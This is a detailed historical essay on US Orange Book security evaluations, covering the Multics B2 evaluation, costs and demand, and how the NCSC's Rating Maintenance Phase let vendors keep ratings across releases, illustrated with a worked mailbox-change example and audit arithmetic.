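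Documentation also caused delays. For C2 and B1, the Orange Book required little design documentation, only a description of the vendor's philosophy of protection and of the interfaces between TCB modules and, at B1, an informal model of the policy. According to Lipner, by the mid-1980s evaluators wanted detailed design documents even at these classes, because they could not understand the systems well enough without them. Commercial vendors' documents were often incomplete or no longer matched the code. The vendors hired people to write new ones, which went to the evaluators and did not guide the developers.

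Evaluators and vendors both had a reasonable case. Evaluators had no basis for approving a system they did not understand, and vendors could not tell from the published requirements how much documentation to prepare. Because they disagreed, vendors were still writing documentation during the evaluation.

At B2 the documents also had to fit together. David Bell, co-author of the mathematical model behind the rules on reading and writing, found nothing in the Multics documents that linked the system's design to the model. He volunteered to draw up a cross-reference showing, for each function that programs could call, which rule of the model it carried out. The developers replied that some functions on his list were not visible at the TCB boundary and that he had left others out. The two sides agreed after a couple more rounds.

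The evaluators also had to look for flaws in the code. Deborah Downs of the Aerospace Corporation led the attempt to break into Multics. Her team first guessed where the system might fail and then investigated those guesses. The evaluators printed all the critical code and read it page by page in a room in the Pentagon basement. They looked especially for places where the system checked a value supplied by a user and then read it again, because the user might have changed it in between.

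This kind of work is slow, but it found serious flaws. The team came up with 106 possible flaws, explored 84 of them and confirmed 70. Three quarters of the confirmed flaws could not be exploited, but five of the rest would have let an attacker take over the whole system. Sibert had expected to find nothing serious, but on the evening after the first day of discussion he wrote an attack that gave him a way into the most privileged part of the system. He demonstrated it to the team the next day. All the flaws were programming mistakes, so a review of the design alone would not have caught them, and Honeywell could repair them without changing the design.

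Analysis of covert channels, the indirect leaks that B2 requires vendors to examine, led to more development work. One participant wrote a tool that passed data from Top Secret down to Unclassified at up to 110 baud, or about ten characters a second. Keith Loepere of Honeywell wrote a program that slowed the whole machine when somebody exploited one of the known channels. Two other developers examined the facility that passed messages between users, found too many problems to repair, and decided to rewrite it. The team testing the internal mail system concluded that it fell far short of B2 and rewrote it too.

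A shortage of evaluators made evaluations take longer. Smith says the NCSC originally did every Orange Book evaluation itself, and he thinks its limited staff explains why it typically completed only about five a year. European governments licensed commercial laboratories to do the same kind of work and completed far more. The NCSC's evaluators also divided their time, and Sibert says that evaluating any one system was never a full-time job for anyone.

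He estimates that the search for flaws in Multics took one to two person-years of effort, spread over about six months. The NCSC's report names eight team members. Eight people working full time for six months would have put in four person-years, so on average the members spent between a quarter and half of their time on the search. A full-time team could have done the same work in two or three months, but more staff would not have shortened every step, because a team also had to wait for vendors to answer questions, write documents and repair code.

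Finally, vendors changed their products during evaluation, often because the evaluators had found something wrong. Sibert says that changes continued in Multics and in nearly every other evaluation, despite the rule that froze the product. Fixes also took time to reach the machines the evaluators used for testing. The changes lengthened the evaluations, but customers received a newer version than a strict freeze would have given them.

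The Multics evaluation took 33 months, and it would have taken longer if the evaluators had waited for everything the Orange Book required. Sibert recalls that they made many compromises to finish, and accepted promises of further testing and documentation. The certificate depended in part on Honeywell completing more documents soon afterwards, but Honeywell never did, because the product was gone within a year.

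### What it cost

The NCSC charged no fee, so almost all of a vendor's cost was its own labor. Smith quotes one vendor's informal estimate that a B1 evaluation finished in the mid-1990s had cost $2.5 million. The accepted figure for a roughly comparable evaluation under the European criteria or the later Common Criteria was about $1 million, even though the vendor had to pay a laboratory. The comparison is loose because the first number comes from a single unnamed vendor and, as Smith notes, experts disagreed about which grades in the different schemes were equivalent. Smith also worked for a company that sold security products.

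Nobody has published a total cost for Multics. Boebert remembers that Honeywell's computer division in Phoenix charged his group so heavily for using the Cambridge developers that he hired his own team. The expense continued after the rating. Every change to the security software went through the normal review, then a separate audit by people trained in the B2 requirements, and then a set of security tests whose output the reviewers also checked. A vendor had to recover these costs from the customers who wanted a rated system, and few wanted one rated B2 or above.

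### Slowness or weak demand

Lipner attributes the short list at B2 and above to weak demand, and his main example is Digital's cancellation of VAX/SVS. He also notes that IBM gave Secure Xenix away instead of continuing to sell it. By 1990 it was also clear that commercial customers did not want mandatory access control, although the Orange Book had counted on them to create a broad market.

Government buyers created less demand for evaluated systems than the policy documents suggest. Multicians notes that the Defense Department directive on evaluation explicitly said that a place on the EPL should have no effect on procurement, though military buyers later began to ask for Orange Book features in their contracts. Smith contrasts the United States with Britain, where the government enforced its rules on buying evaluated security products. In his account, almost every system that earned a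 high rating ended up as a special-purpose product for the military or the intelligence agencies.

Lipner writes that no vendor started on a new system for B2 or above in the years when the NCSC shifted its attention to C2. This is his strongest evidence that slow evaluation was not the bottleneck, because if it had been, new B2 and B3 candidates should have been waiting for evaluation.

His counts are consistent with his claim that such products were disappearing in the 1990s, even though 12 of the 15 evaluations at B2, B3 and A1 were completed after 1990. The three completed by then were of Multics, SCOMP and a secure network product. The later 12 include two evaluations of Secure Xenix and several of SCOMP's successors, systems that dated from the 1980s. One would expect this if vendors had stopped submitting new designs while old ones were still being evaluated or returning in new versions.

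Demand also explains the end of Multics better than slow evaluation does. Bull canceled it nine months after the rating, while the rated release was still the newest, so version lag cannot have been the reason. Company politics probably played a part too. Boebert says that Honeywell's Phoenix division resented the project because it threatened the division's planned successor to its own operating system. Bull then began designing Opus, a follow-on to Multics intended for a B3 rating, but canceled that too in 1988.

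Still, a slow and expensive evaluation process can itself reduce demand. The Multicians account of VAX/SVS gives two reasons for its cancellation. Lipner said too few customers wanted to buy it, and Digital expected to spend too much on developing and evaluating network support and a graphical interface. Customers in 1990 wanted networks and windows, but at A1 every such feature would have needed formal specification and analysis. A vendor could leave these features out and sell to very few customers, or include them and pay for an evaluation that sales would probably not cover.

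Weak demand better explains why so few systems appeared at B2 and above, since it accounts both for the systems vendors never started and for those they abandoned after the hard work was done. Slow evaluation better explains why the systems that did appear lacked features and were expensive to update. Lipner's view deserves some weight because he worked for Digital at the time, but he also thinks that the Orange Book as a whole did more harm than good. The record doesn't show how many vendors decided not to start because they expected a long evaluation.

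### The NCSC's own Multics machine

The NCSC had a direct interest in the outcome of the Multics evaluation because its own Dockmaster service ran on Multics. According to the Multicians' *Site History* (2012), the machine arrived with one processor in July 1984, more than a year before Multics was rated. The NCSC expanded it to three processors in 1986, the year Bull canceled Multics. The NCSC used the system's labels, and its administrators modified them to provide several hundred more categories.

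In about 1996, the Center wrote that the NSA tried to be an exemplary customer for the products it recommended to others. At the time, the NSA's Dockmaster still ran on Multics, which its vendor had given up a decade earlier and whose last release was about three years old.

Slow evaluation did not cause this. The NCSC's rating for Multics was current when it was awarded, and no faster procedure could have produced a newer version after the vendor stopped developing the product. A wider choice of B2 systems might have helped, so the case is evidence of weak demand. Dockmaster shut down on 31 March 1998, twelve and a half years after Multics earned its rating. Its replacement was supposedly a Data General machine running UNIX.

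## How the Rating Maintenance Phase worked

The NCSC could do nothing when a vendor abandoned a rated product, as Bull did with Multics. It created the Rating Maintenance Phase (RAMP) for vendors that kept issuing new releases. Hammer, whose rulebook of 23 June 1989 was the first full description of RAMP, gives the program's purpose as "to provide currently available trusted products."

RAMP predates the 1989 rules described below. One account from 1992 dates it to 1987, and the National Computer Security Center outlined it in the vendor guide of March 1988. Later revisions, including the Center's *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document Version 2* (1995), updated the 1989 rules.

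The vendor's own staff analyzed the changes, so the NCSC did not have to repeat the evaluation. The NCSC trained the staff, approved their procedures, inspected their records and questioned them in person. It then based its decision on a summary of the evidence.

### What RAMP covered

In 1989 RAMP applied only to C1, C2 and B1 ratings, although the Center had written in 1988 that it meant to extend the program to the higher classes and to networks as it gained experience.

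RAMP covered operating systems and some layered products, which are programs that run on top of another product, often one from a different company. The vendor of a layered product had to analyze changes in the underlying product as thoroughly as changes in its own, which Hammer thought was practically impossible without the other company's help. RAMP did not cover networks, because the NCSC had not yet decided how to handle them. It also excluded subsystems, which are add-on devices or programs that supply particular security functions, such as checking passwords. The NCSC thought it more suitable to evaluate a subsystem again when it changed.

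Any vendor seeking a new C1, C2 or B1 rating had to take part in the Rating Maintenance Phase, but products already on the EPL could stay there without joining. Participants were supposed to pursue rating maintenance continuously, but a vendor could leave, normally at the end of a release cycle, if it no longer considered ratings for further releases essential.

Under RAMP, a new release could only keep the original product's rating or receive a D, which ended the program for that product. A vendor that had improved a C2 system enough to deserve a B1 still needed a full evaluation.

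### Preparations during the first evaluation

Vendors often had several versions in development at once, so some of the changes that RAMP would have to account for might begin while evaluators were still studying the original product. A vendor therefore had to declare its intention to join RAMP early, in the proposal that opened the evaluation, before the vendor assistance phase. In the preliminary technical review, the evaluators then assessed how well the vendor understood change control and advised it on the plan it would have to write.

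The vendor appointed a "responsible corporate officer", who answered to the NCSC for the whole effort and had to be senior enough to commit the company's money. The officer chose one or more Vendor Security Analysts, the employees who would supervise or carry out the technical work and defend it before the TRB. Hammer advised against choosing very junior staff, who would lack influence, or very senior staff, who would lack time. Ideally, an analyst worked full-time on one product.

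The NCSC wanted candidates to have at least a year's experience with the product, and either five years of professional work with computers or a degree in computer science or a similar subject. In 1989 they took a three-week course near Baltimore and Washington. Starting in 1990, the NCSC planned to replace this with a correspondence course supervised by a colleague at the vendor, followed by about a week in Maryland. There the trainees would practice on a sample TCB and take an oral exam in which they defended a product before a mock TRB.

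The NCSC sent the vendor each candidate's scores and a recommendation but did not certify anyone. The vendor could use a weak candidate against the NCSC's advice. Hammer conceded that a course of this length could not prepare someone to run an evaluation unsupervised, but he thought it was enough for someone who started from a system that evaluators had already examined.

The vendor also wrote a Rating Maintenance Plan, setting out how it would analyze, approve, test and record every change. The NCSC judged each plan against a generic model, which it had based on interviews with numerous vendors about how they revised their products. A vendor could keep its own methods if they were at least as effective. Once the NCSC had approved the plan, the vendor had to follow it exactly and needed permission to amend it, even if only to replace an analyst who had left.

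The NCSC completed the Initial Product Assessment Report only after approving the plan, and the TRB needed that report before it could accept a product for formal evaluation. The plan also had to be in force before the vendor began developing the version that would replace the one under evaluation. A vendor that was slow to write its plan therefore delayed both its rating and its next release.

### How the vendor controlled changes

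RAMP depended on two activities, security analysis and configuration management. Security analysis meant designing, examining and testing changes to make sure they did not compromise the product's security. It began by finding every effect a change had on the TCB. A change had a direct effect if it altered or added to the TCB's code or documents, and an indirect effect if it left these unchanged but altered how some part of the TCB worked.

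Configuration management is the systematic control of changes across a whole system. The vendor divided the product into configuration items, such as individual modules of code, gave each one an identifier, and recorded the date, author and reason for every change. The evaluated release was the baseline, so an unbroken series of records connected it to the newest release. For this purpose, Hammer defined the TCB more broadly than the Orange Book did, adding the tests, manuals, design documents and development tools. For hardware, the NCSC relied on functional testing instead.

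Items that were too small would give auditors too many records to review, while an item that was too large could hide several changes and the connections between them. Hammer suggested large items for the parts of the system that the vendor expected to leave alone and small ones for the parts likely to change.

The Orange Book required configuration management only from B2 upward, but RAMP also required it of vendors of C1, C2 and B1 products. Many already had some form of it. According to Hammer, the typical weakness was in the security analysis, and the record-keeping was usually better.

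### One change from request to release

Suppose a vendor holds a B1 rating for release 4.0 of an operating system and is developing release 4.1. Database customers complain that their programs are slow to exchange data through files, so an engineer proposes a new system call that lets one program post a message to a named mailbox in memory and another collect it.

The proposal enters the process as a Service Improvement Request, the formal record that RAMP required for every proposed change. Somebody then screens it for effects on the TCB. The mailbox code will run inside the operating system's kernel, so it affects the TCB and needs a security analysis. For a new font in an unprivileged text editor, the vendor could have skipped the security analysis, but the change would still have gone through the later reviews in case the screening was wrong.

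The analyst starts with the direct effects. A mailbox holds data, so it needs a label, and the system must apply the mandatory access rules to it. Posting a message is a write. Collecting one looks like a read, but it also removes the message from the mailbox, and the sender may notice that it has gone. Collecting therefore has to satisfy both conditions:

*h*(s) ≥ *h*(o) and *h*(s) ≤ *h*(o), with *C*(s) ⊇ *C*(o) and *C*(s) ⊆ *C*(o).

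Both can hold only if the program and the mailbox have the same level and categories. The engineer had assumed that a Top Secret program could collect from a Secret mailbox, and the analyst has to rule that out.

Because the mailbox has a name, the analyst treats it as one of the "named objects" to which the Orange Book requires controlled access, so it gets an owner and a list of permitted users. The system must also record in the audit trail who opens it.

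A change can indirectly affect a program that nobody planned to modify. For example, the tool administrators use to search the audit trail skips any type of record it does not recognize. Unless the vendor updates the tool, the system will log every use of a mailbox, but administrators will not see the entries.

The analyst also has to consider how changes interact. Release 4.1 already includes an approved change that saves time by no longer clearing the kernel's message buffers between uses. That was safe because only the kernel read those buffers. The new change will let ordinary programs read them too. Neither change is dangerous alone, but together they could let a Secret program receive the remains of a Top Secret message.

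The engineers propose to leave the buffers as they are and put a warning in the manual, because clearing them would cancel part of the gain in speed. The rules did not allow this. A vendor could choose how to make a change secure, but could not give up security for performance, cost or sales. The engineers can either withdraw the earlier improvement or clear a buffer whenever a mailbox takes it over. They choose to clear the buffers, which takes less time.

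The design then goes to the vendor's Configuration Control Board, which had to approve every change before anyone implemented it. At least one analyst sat on this board with the same rights as the other members. If the board approved a change that the analyst considered unsafe, the analyst could appeal to the responsible corporate officer, who could veto the change. The board approves the mailbox and issues three Engineering Change Orders, covering the new call, the clearing of buffers and the audit tool. Each order carries the number of the original request and specifies the changes to code, tests and documents.

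Programmers write the code in a working copy of the system, and a separate group writes new tests, as the rules advised. In one test, a Top Secret program tries to post to a Secret mailbox, and the system correctly refuses. In another, a program collects a short message, examines the rest of the buffer, and finds somebody else's data there, because the code clears only as much of the buffer as the new message will fill.

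The results go to a second body, the Configuration Review Board, which could have the same members as the first. It checks that the programmers have implemented the approved change correctly and altered nothing else. It rejects the buffer change. Because the code is at fault and the design is sound, the work returns to the change-order stage. If the design were flawed, the vendor would have to start again or drop the idea. After the repair, every test succeeds and the board accepts all three change orders.

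Finally, the vendor merges the code into the product and updates its documents. The users' guide now explains mailboxes, the administrators' manual describes the new audit records, and the design documents include the equal-label rule. The analyst makes sure the files preserve the request, the arguments about its effects, the change orders and the test results, including those of the failed test. The vendor must be able to use these records to compare the code from any two dates line by line and say which change order caused each difference.

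### Audits and inspections

A Vendor Security Analyst carried out a RAMP audit at least once in every release cycle. The analyst first checked that the records were complete and consistent, that the product contained only approved changes, and that the tests and documents matched the code. The analyst then reviewed all the security analysis done for a random sample of past requests.

If the sample included the mailbox request, the analyst would follow it from the first proposal to the finished code. The analyst might find that the vendor had updated the printed administrators' manual but not the test plan. The vendor could then correct the mistake before the NCSC saw it.

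The vendor had to complete its first RAMP audit during the original evaluation. The evaluators treated the audit as part of the product's test suite, and the TRB had to approve it in the session on testing. This added work for both sides, and Hammer acknowledges that RAMP made the first evaluation more laborious. In the lag model, a vendor accepted a somewhat longer *E* for its first rating in return for prompt ratings afterwards.

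The NCSC held an interim review after each audit. The reviewers, who did not always visit the vendor, checked whether it was following its plan and whether the analysts understood every change well enough to explain it. They gave the most attention to an analyst's first review, because later approvals depended heavily on how much the NCSC trusted that analyst.

The NCSC also inspected vendors at irregular times, on average less than once per release cycle, with only a few days' notice. These inspections were more thorough. A team might pick several recent changes, such as the mailbox, and reconstruct every decision behind them. It looked for errors in the analysis, gaps in the evidence and cases where the vendor had put something else ahead of security.

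Between reviews, the vendor dealt with one technical contact at the NCSC. The vendor's lead analyst sent this contact an informal report every quarter over Dockmaster. The contact was available for major questions, but the NCSC discouraged vendors from referring routine decisions to the contact. If the contact had made those decisions, the NCSC would again have been doing the analysis that RAMP gave to vendors.

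### The report and the hearing

The vendor could file a Rating Maintenance Report once it had finished all changes to release 4.1 and rerun the entire test suite. The report was less detailed than the evidence for an evaluation but more detailed than a published evaluation report. It listed the hardware and the software modules of the TCB, discussed any new interpretations of the Orange Book, and described every change order. One or two sentences were enough for a change that did not affect the TCB, but one that did needed at least a paragraph, under headings that Hammer suggested. The entry for the mailbox call might read as follows.

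| Heading | Entry for the mailbox call |
|---|---|
| Module changed | Kernel message module |
| Effects visible to users | Programs can create mailboxes, post messages and collect them |
| Effect on the TCB | Yes |
| Relevant criteria | Mandatory and discretionary access control, clearing of storage before reuse, audit |
| Design issues and solutions | Collecting requires equal labels; the kernel clears a buffer when a mailbox takes it over |
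| Tests | New tests of labels, permissions, audit records and leftover data; all succeed after one repair |
| Pointers | Lines of code changed, test records, design document |

The report also included a forecast of major changes over the next two release cycles or the next 18 months, whichever was longer. The NCSC used it to judge how long RAMP could continue, since a product could change so much that it was effectively new. RAMP could always cover changes that had no effect on the TCB, but seldom changes to the system's architecture. Hammer gave no formula for the cases in between. The NCSC tried to warn a vendor at least one cycle before a product would need a new evaluation, so that the vendor could apply while its current releases still had ratings, but it did not guarantee this warning.

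Along with the report, the vendor supplied the current plan with every amendment marked, the original evaluation report with marked changes updating it for the new release, a clean copy of that revised report, and a draft of the EPL entry. Only the clean copy and the draft entry were for the public. The responsible corporate officer and all the recognized analysts signed the cover letter, in which the officer accepted full responsibility for the contents.

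The technical contact passed the report to NCSC evaluators, who pointed out weak passages and points the TRB was likely to question. After the analysts revised it, the contact sent it to the board, which might reply with written comments before meeting the analysts in person. At that hearing, the analyst responsible for a change described it and answered questions from memory and any papers in the room. The mailbox would be an obvious subject, since its equal-label rule and the conflict over the buffers both raised complex security questions. If the answers did not satisfy the board, it asked for more evidence.

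A new analyst faced more general questions about the product and the procedures. Even experienced analysts could not count on the board to remember earlier hearings, which is one reason the vendor marked every change in its documents.

The board then recommended for or against extending the rating, and the head of the NCSC's product evaluation division decided. If the head approved, release 4.1 went onto the EPL with the same B1 rating as 4.0.

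How soon a new release was listed depended largely on the time between the last change and the release. A vendor that summarized the evidence while making the changes could file its report as soon as they ended, leaving the remaining weeks before the release for the NCSC's review. If the review took six weeks and the vendor shipped six weeks after filing, the listing and the release would coincide. Hammer says only that the final steps should take "a short time" when the vendor had done everything properly. He set no deadline for the NCSC, so even a vendor with perfect paperwork could have to wait.

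### When something went wrong

Vendor Security Analysts worked for the company whose release they might delay, and the officer with veto power was an executive of the same company. The NCSC could inspect only some of their decisions, so it relied partly on severe penalties for dishonesty. If a vendor knowingly misrepresented its product or procedures, the NCSC permanently ended RAMP for that product and withdrew the ratings of the affected release and any later release that depended on it. It then investigated earlier releases and withdrew ratings back to the first known failure. It would never again accept the analysts responsible as representatives of any product.

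The NCSC treated honest mistakes in the product differently from those in the process. It was lenient about bugs, and about design mistakes unless the repair required a new architecture. Missing records were more serious, and the NCSC usually withdrew the ratings of all affected releases, at least temporarily.

Losing a record was more serious than a programming error, even though only the error could expose users' data, because the NCSC had not evaluated release 4.1. Its only reason to believe that 4.1 met B1 was the series of records leading back to 4.0. A vendor could use those records to find an error, trace it through every affected version and repair it. If records were missing, nobody could show that 4.1 deserved 4.0's rating, however good the code was.

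Penalties applied only to ratings gained through RAMP, so in the worst case a vendor was left with just the rating for its originally evaluated release.

### What it cost the vendor

Hammer lists four kinds of cost but gives no figures. A vendor paid to train its analysts and write its plan, to go through an evaluation that now included RAMP, to follow the procedures for every change, and to prepare and defend its reports. The total depended on how the company already worked. A vendor with good change records mainly had to add security analysis, while one without them had to reorganize its development.

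The reporting work increased with the number of releases. A vendor that released a version every three months and wanted each one rated had to complete four audits, file four sets of documents and appear before the TRB four times each year. It also needed at least one recognized analyst whenever the work was under way, so it was sensible to train a second in case the first resigned.

If the estimate that Smith quotes for a B1 evaluation is roughly right, a company that would otherwise have sent every second or third release through a full evaluation could spend a great deal on RAMP and still save money. A company that wanted one rating for one contract could not expect that saving, but under the 1989 rules it still had to train an analyst, write a plan and pass the first audit before it could get a C2 or B1 rating.

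## What RAMP achieved and why higher classes were harder

The NSA replaced Hammer's rules within a few years. It announced new requirements for C2 and B1 products on Dockmaster on 19 December 1991, and the first requirements for B2, B3 and A1 on 30 September 1992. The National Computer Security Center combined both sets in version 2 of its program document, dated 1 March 1995. Olin Sibert, who had helped evaluate Multics, was one of its five authors, and people from the vendor community helped with the rewriting.

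### Looser rules for C2 and B1

The 1989 rules required every report to include a forecast of major changes. By 1995 the NCSC had dropped formal review of future changes at C2 and B1. It explained that such review required a degree of planning and commitment that was "not appropriate in commercial product development", and that standard commercial practice was good enough to maintain these ratings.

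That explanation is the clearest evidence of trouble with the first scheme. The Center gave no examples, so vendors may have refused to commit themselves or submitted forecasts that turned out wrong.

Other requirements became more general. The 1989 rules required two boards, one to approve changes and another to check the finished work. The 1995 requirements mention neither board, and vendors only had to argue convincingly that their own procedures could deal with every change.

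Reports became shorter too. In 1989 every change that affected the TCB needed at least a paragraph. In 1995 the Center suggested full descriptions only for major security-relevant changes, and a title of one or two lines with a reference number for the rest.

A product in RAMP had to meet new interpretations of the Orange Book. But if the sole purpose of a release was to fix a critical security flaw, the Center now thought it wrong to delay it because the product did not yet meet a recent interpretation. The vendor and the program's managers would instead agree on a reasonable time for full compliance.

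However, the NCSC did more checking of its own. Its technical contact now had to audit each vendor at least once per cycle, read the description of every change, and give the TRB a written assessment four weeks before its meeting.

The 1995 document also contains a timetable for the last steps, which Hammer had left open. The vendor submitted its papers four weeks before the TRB session. The board then had up to a week to post its recommendation, and management had another week to decide, so approval took about six weeks from filing. Sessions were held in the middle of the month, and a vendor that missed one probably waited at least another month.

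In the lag model, a vendor that filed on the day of release had a listing delay *m* of about a month and a half. The current release therefore had a rating 75 percent of the time if the vendor released every six months, and 50 percent if it released every three. Missing one session raised *m* to two and a half months and cut these shares to 58 and 17 percent. Vendors could avoid the delay by filing six weeks before release, but only if they had stopped changing the code by then.

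Vendors could also face a delay they did not control, because the board would not consider a release until the evaluation report on the previous version was complete. If the wait was nine months, as it was for the Multics report, a vendor on a three-month cycle could not have gotten either of its next two releases rated on time.

### Evidence of results

Vendors evidently used RAMP. The National Computer Security Center mentions that faster hardware was a very common reason for rating maintenance, and it drew its advice on writing plans from the plans it had already seen. It ran the training class for analysts about twice a year.

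The 1995 document does not give the number of B1 ratings that the NCSC extended, the releases involved or the time from release to listing. In about 1996 the NCSC told vendors that they could reasonably expect RAMP to take "far less time than an evaluation", depending on the vendor and the complexity of the change, but it gave no measurements.

Digital received three B1 ratings for successive versions of SEVMS between 1994 and 1996, which is the result RAMP was meant to produce. But the NCSC then expected a full B1 evaluation to take about a year, so Digital could also have earned the ratings through separate evaluations.

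These sources are therefore not enough to calculate a success rate. That would require the date of each EPL entry and the date the vendor began selling that version, which vendors gave the NCSC in their quarterly reports. It would also require a record of the releases that the TRB rejected or that vendors decided not to submit. Those releases left no entry on the list, so a count of entries would make RAMP look more successful than it was.

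### The case for trusting the vendor

The argument for RAMP was that a second full evaluation of a product would repeat a lot of work for little gain. According to the National Computer Security Center, the most difficult part of an evaluation was for the NSA and the vendor to agree on what the requirements meant for a particular product. Once they had agreed, the vendor could generally maintain that understanding through later releases, even if it made significant changes. The long disputes over clearing storage and over "named objects" support this, and a new release would seldom reopen them.

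The argument also depends on a sound first evaluation. If the evaluators had overlooked a flaw or misread a requirement, later releases inherited the mistake, and no outsider re-examined the whole system. The Center replied that RAMP was "not intended to promulgate mistakes or bad decisions", and it made vendors correct any mistake that anyone found, but mistakes that nobody noticed would remain. This is a modest weakness at C2 and B1, because evaluations at those classes could miss errors in the code, and a second one might have missed the same flaw.

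A harder assumption to meet is that an analyst can tell what a change affects. A release with 200 changes contains 19,900 pairs, too many to check, and any pair could conflict in the way the mailbox and the uncleared buffers did. The rules required analysts to consider cumulative effects, but in practice they had to know the design well enough to see which combinations mattered.

Vendors generally had to rerun the entire test suite for every release, because the Center considered it "infeasible to determine with confidence" which tests the changes could not have affected. A vendor could run fewer tests only if it justified the omission to the TRB.

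Small changes also add up. Suppose that each release alters 5 percent of the modules in the TCB, picked at random. After ten releases, about 40 percent of the modules differ from those the evaluators examined, although the board has never seen more than 5 percent change at once. Hammer had already written that cumulative changes could end a product's eligibility just as one large change could.

The forecast of future changes had been one way to anticipate that point, so the NCSC weakened its answer to this objection when it dropped the forecast. A C2 or B1 vendor could still ask the board about the vendor's plans, and the NSA could still stop RAMP for a product that had changed too much. But the NCSC admitted that nobody had established an objective measure of "too much".

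By 1995, analysts' training consisted of only 80 to 100 hours of self-study and a five-day class near Baltimore, where they practiced on Trusted MINIX, which was based on the small operating system in Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook. But they knew their own product much better than the evaluators, who, according to the National Computer Security Center, needed two or three weeks of instruction from the vendor before they could begin.

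An analyst with that knowledge could still misjudge a change, and the 1995 definitions made such an error harder for the board to see. The Center kept its broad test for effects on the TCB but added a narrower one, under which a change was "security-relevant" only if it directly affected the upkeep of security data or a mechanism that enforced the security policy. In the mailbox example, the earlier decision to stop clearing the kernel's message buffers might not have met this definition, because no user's program could read the buffers at the time. It could then have reached the board as a one-line title. As a safeguard, the technical contact had to examine every change, including those the vendor had classed as irrelevant.

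### Conflict of interest and the audits

The most obvious objection to RAMP is that the analysts worked for the vendor. A careful analyst could make the company miss a shipping date, and the company decided the analyst's pay and promotion. The National Computer Security Center called the analyst, in effect, the NSA's representative inside the vendor, and by 1995 it expected analysts to have authority to approve changes. That gave them more standing than a seat on a board did, but the vendor still employed them.

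RAMP also relied on audits and penalties. As a rule of thumb, the Center suggested auditing about 10 percent of the evidence and spending 70 percent of the effort on major security-relevant changes, 20 percent on minor ones and 10 percent on the remainder. If a release had 200 changes and an auditor checked 20 of them in those proportions, the sample would include 14 major changes, 4 minor ones and 2 others.

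| Type of change | Number in the release | Number checked | Chance that a given change is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, security-relevant | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Minor, security-relevant | 60 | 4 | 7% |
| Not security-relevant | 120 | 2 | 2% |

An auditor would probably find a bad analysis of a major change, but would almost certainly miss a dangerous change that the analyst had wrongly put in the last group instead of marking it as important.

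Repeated audits are more likely to catch habitual shortcuts. If an analyst skimped on one change in every cycle and the auditors drew a simple random sample of 10 percent of the changes, they would have a 41 percent chance of catching at least one such case within five cycles. A vendor that knowingly misrepresented its work permanently lost RAMP for that product, so even a moderate chance of discovery was a serious threat.

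Advance notice made the audits weaker than they appear from these figures. By 1995 a vendor could expect at least ten working days' warning of an irregular inspection, up from a few days in 1989. For the regular NSA audit, the Center suggested telling the analyst exactly which evidence to produce, probably a week or two ahead. Vendors could use the time to find their files, but a careless vendor could also use it to write missing analysis.

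The NSA's technical contact had to audit the vendor and assess its report, but also had to represent the vendor's point of view in technical discussions among evaluators. The Center dealt with this conflict by letting the contact argue the vendor's case in the Dockmaster forum and then post a reply against it in a personal capacity.

The argument for RAMP is still fairly strong for C2 and B1. These classes gave limited assurance, so an imperfect analysis of changes lost little of it. The Center also considered continual re-evaluation "both impractical and impossible", so without RAMP most buyers would have had a new release that nobody outside the vendor had examined.

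### Properties of the whole system

Under the 1989 rules, a product version could hold a B2, B3 or A1 rating only if evaluators had examined that exact version. Multics releases between then and September 1992 would therefore have needed their own evaluations to keep the B2 rating.

There were good reasons to treat B2 and higher classes differently from C2 and B1. Many C2 and B1 requirements concern separate features, such as an audit trail or labels on files, and an analyst can check whether a change affects them. From B2 upward, evaluators also drew conclusions about the system as a whole, and one local change can make such a conclusion false.

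Covert channels, for example, can leak faster on new hardware even when the software is unchanged. If processor speed limited the 110-baud leak in Multics, the same software would leak at about 220 baud on a machine twice as fast. A second processor can make the leak worse, because two programs running at the same time can signal to each other without waiting for their turns. The vendor therefore has to measure the channels again on the new machine, even though the list of software changes does not show that this is necessary.

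The structure of the TCB can deteriorate without any single bad decision. For example, engineers might move one small routine into the kernel of a B3 system in each release to make it faster. Each routine is correct and passes its tests, so an analyst who considers it alone has little reason to object. After a dozen releases, however, the kernel may no longer be small enough for the thorough analysis that a B3 rating requires.

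The formal model shows the problem most exactly. Let *S* be the set of secure states of the system, *s*₀ its starting state, and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ the operations that programs can request. The security argument requires that

*s*₀ ∈ *S*, and *f*ᵢ(*s*) ∈ *S* for every *s* in *S* and every *i* from 1 to *n*.

If both conditions hold, no sequence of operations can take the system out of *S*. This conclusion no longer follows if even one operation fails the second condition.

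If a vendor adds an operation that uses only existing kinds of objects, the analyst has to check only that operation. Adding a mailbox is harder because it is a new kind of object. The definition of a secure state has to cover mailboxes too, which changes the set *S*, so the analyst must check all the old operations against the new set.

Suppose the system already has an operation that moves a trusted program from Secret to Top Secret after closing its Secret files. The operation was safe when the evaluators examined it, and the new release did not change it. But it does not close mailboxes, so the program arrives at Top Secret with a Secret mailbox still open and can post Top Secret data to it.

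Evaluators at B2 and above also tried to break into the system, which a vendor could not easily do to its own product. The Center described penetration testing as adversarial by nature and relied entirely on the evaluators for it in a first evaluation. A new release could introduce programming mistakes like those in Multics without a design change that an analyst would notice.

### RAMP from B2 to A1 after 1992

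When the NSA extended RAMP to the higher classes, it accepted much of this reasoning. Vendors still did most of the work, but NSA evaluators took back part of the analysis.

| Task | C2 and B1 | B2, B3 and A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of planned changes | Only in special cases | At the start of every cycle |
| Security analysis | The vendor's analysts | The vendor's analysts, with NSA evaluators where the changes called for them |
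| Penetration testing | None required | For all but very simple changes |
| Covert channel analysis and study of the system's architecture | None required | Results in every report |
| Matching the formal specification to the code | None required | A1 only |

The cycle began with a Future Change Review Board, whose members came from the TRB, the senior evaluators and the program's managers. Three weeks before it met, the vendor sent a summary of the changes it planned. At the meeting, the vendor's analyst presented the changes with a preliminary security analysis, and the board recommended how much work they needed, from the vendor's routine analysis alone to a significant evaluation by several NSA evaluators. The National Computer Security Center gave the example of a move from one processor to several, which would probably need a covert channel specialist. NSA management then decided whether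 and how to proceed.

The NSA could also assign its own evaluators to read the code and judge whether the system was still modular. The Center wanted this option because vendors' analysts were usually developers, who might not be objective about the structure of software they had helped write.

These measures met the main objections to trusting the vendor, but they made rating maintenance more like another evaluation. The extra evaluators came from the same small staff whose shortage had slowed the first evaluations. A later B2 release might need a two-month search, a third as long as the one for Multics. If that search started after the release shipped and the TRB then took six weeks, the delay *m* would be about three and a half months. With a release every six months, the current release would have a rating only 42 percent of the time.

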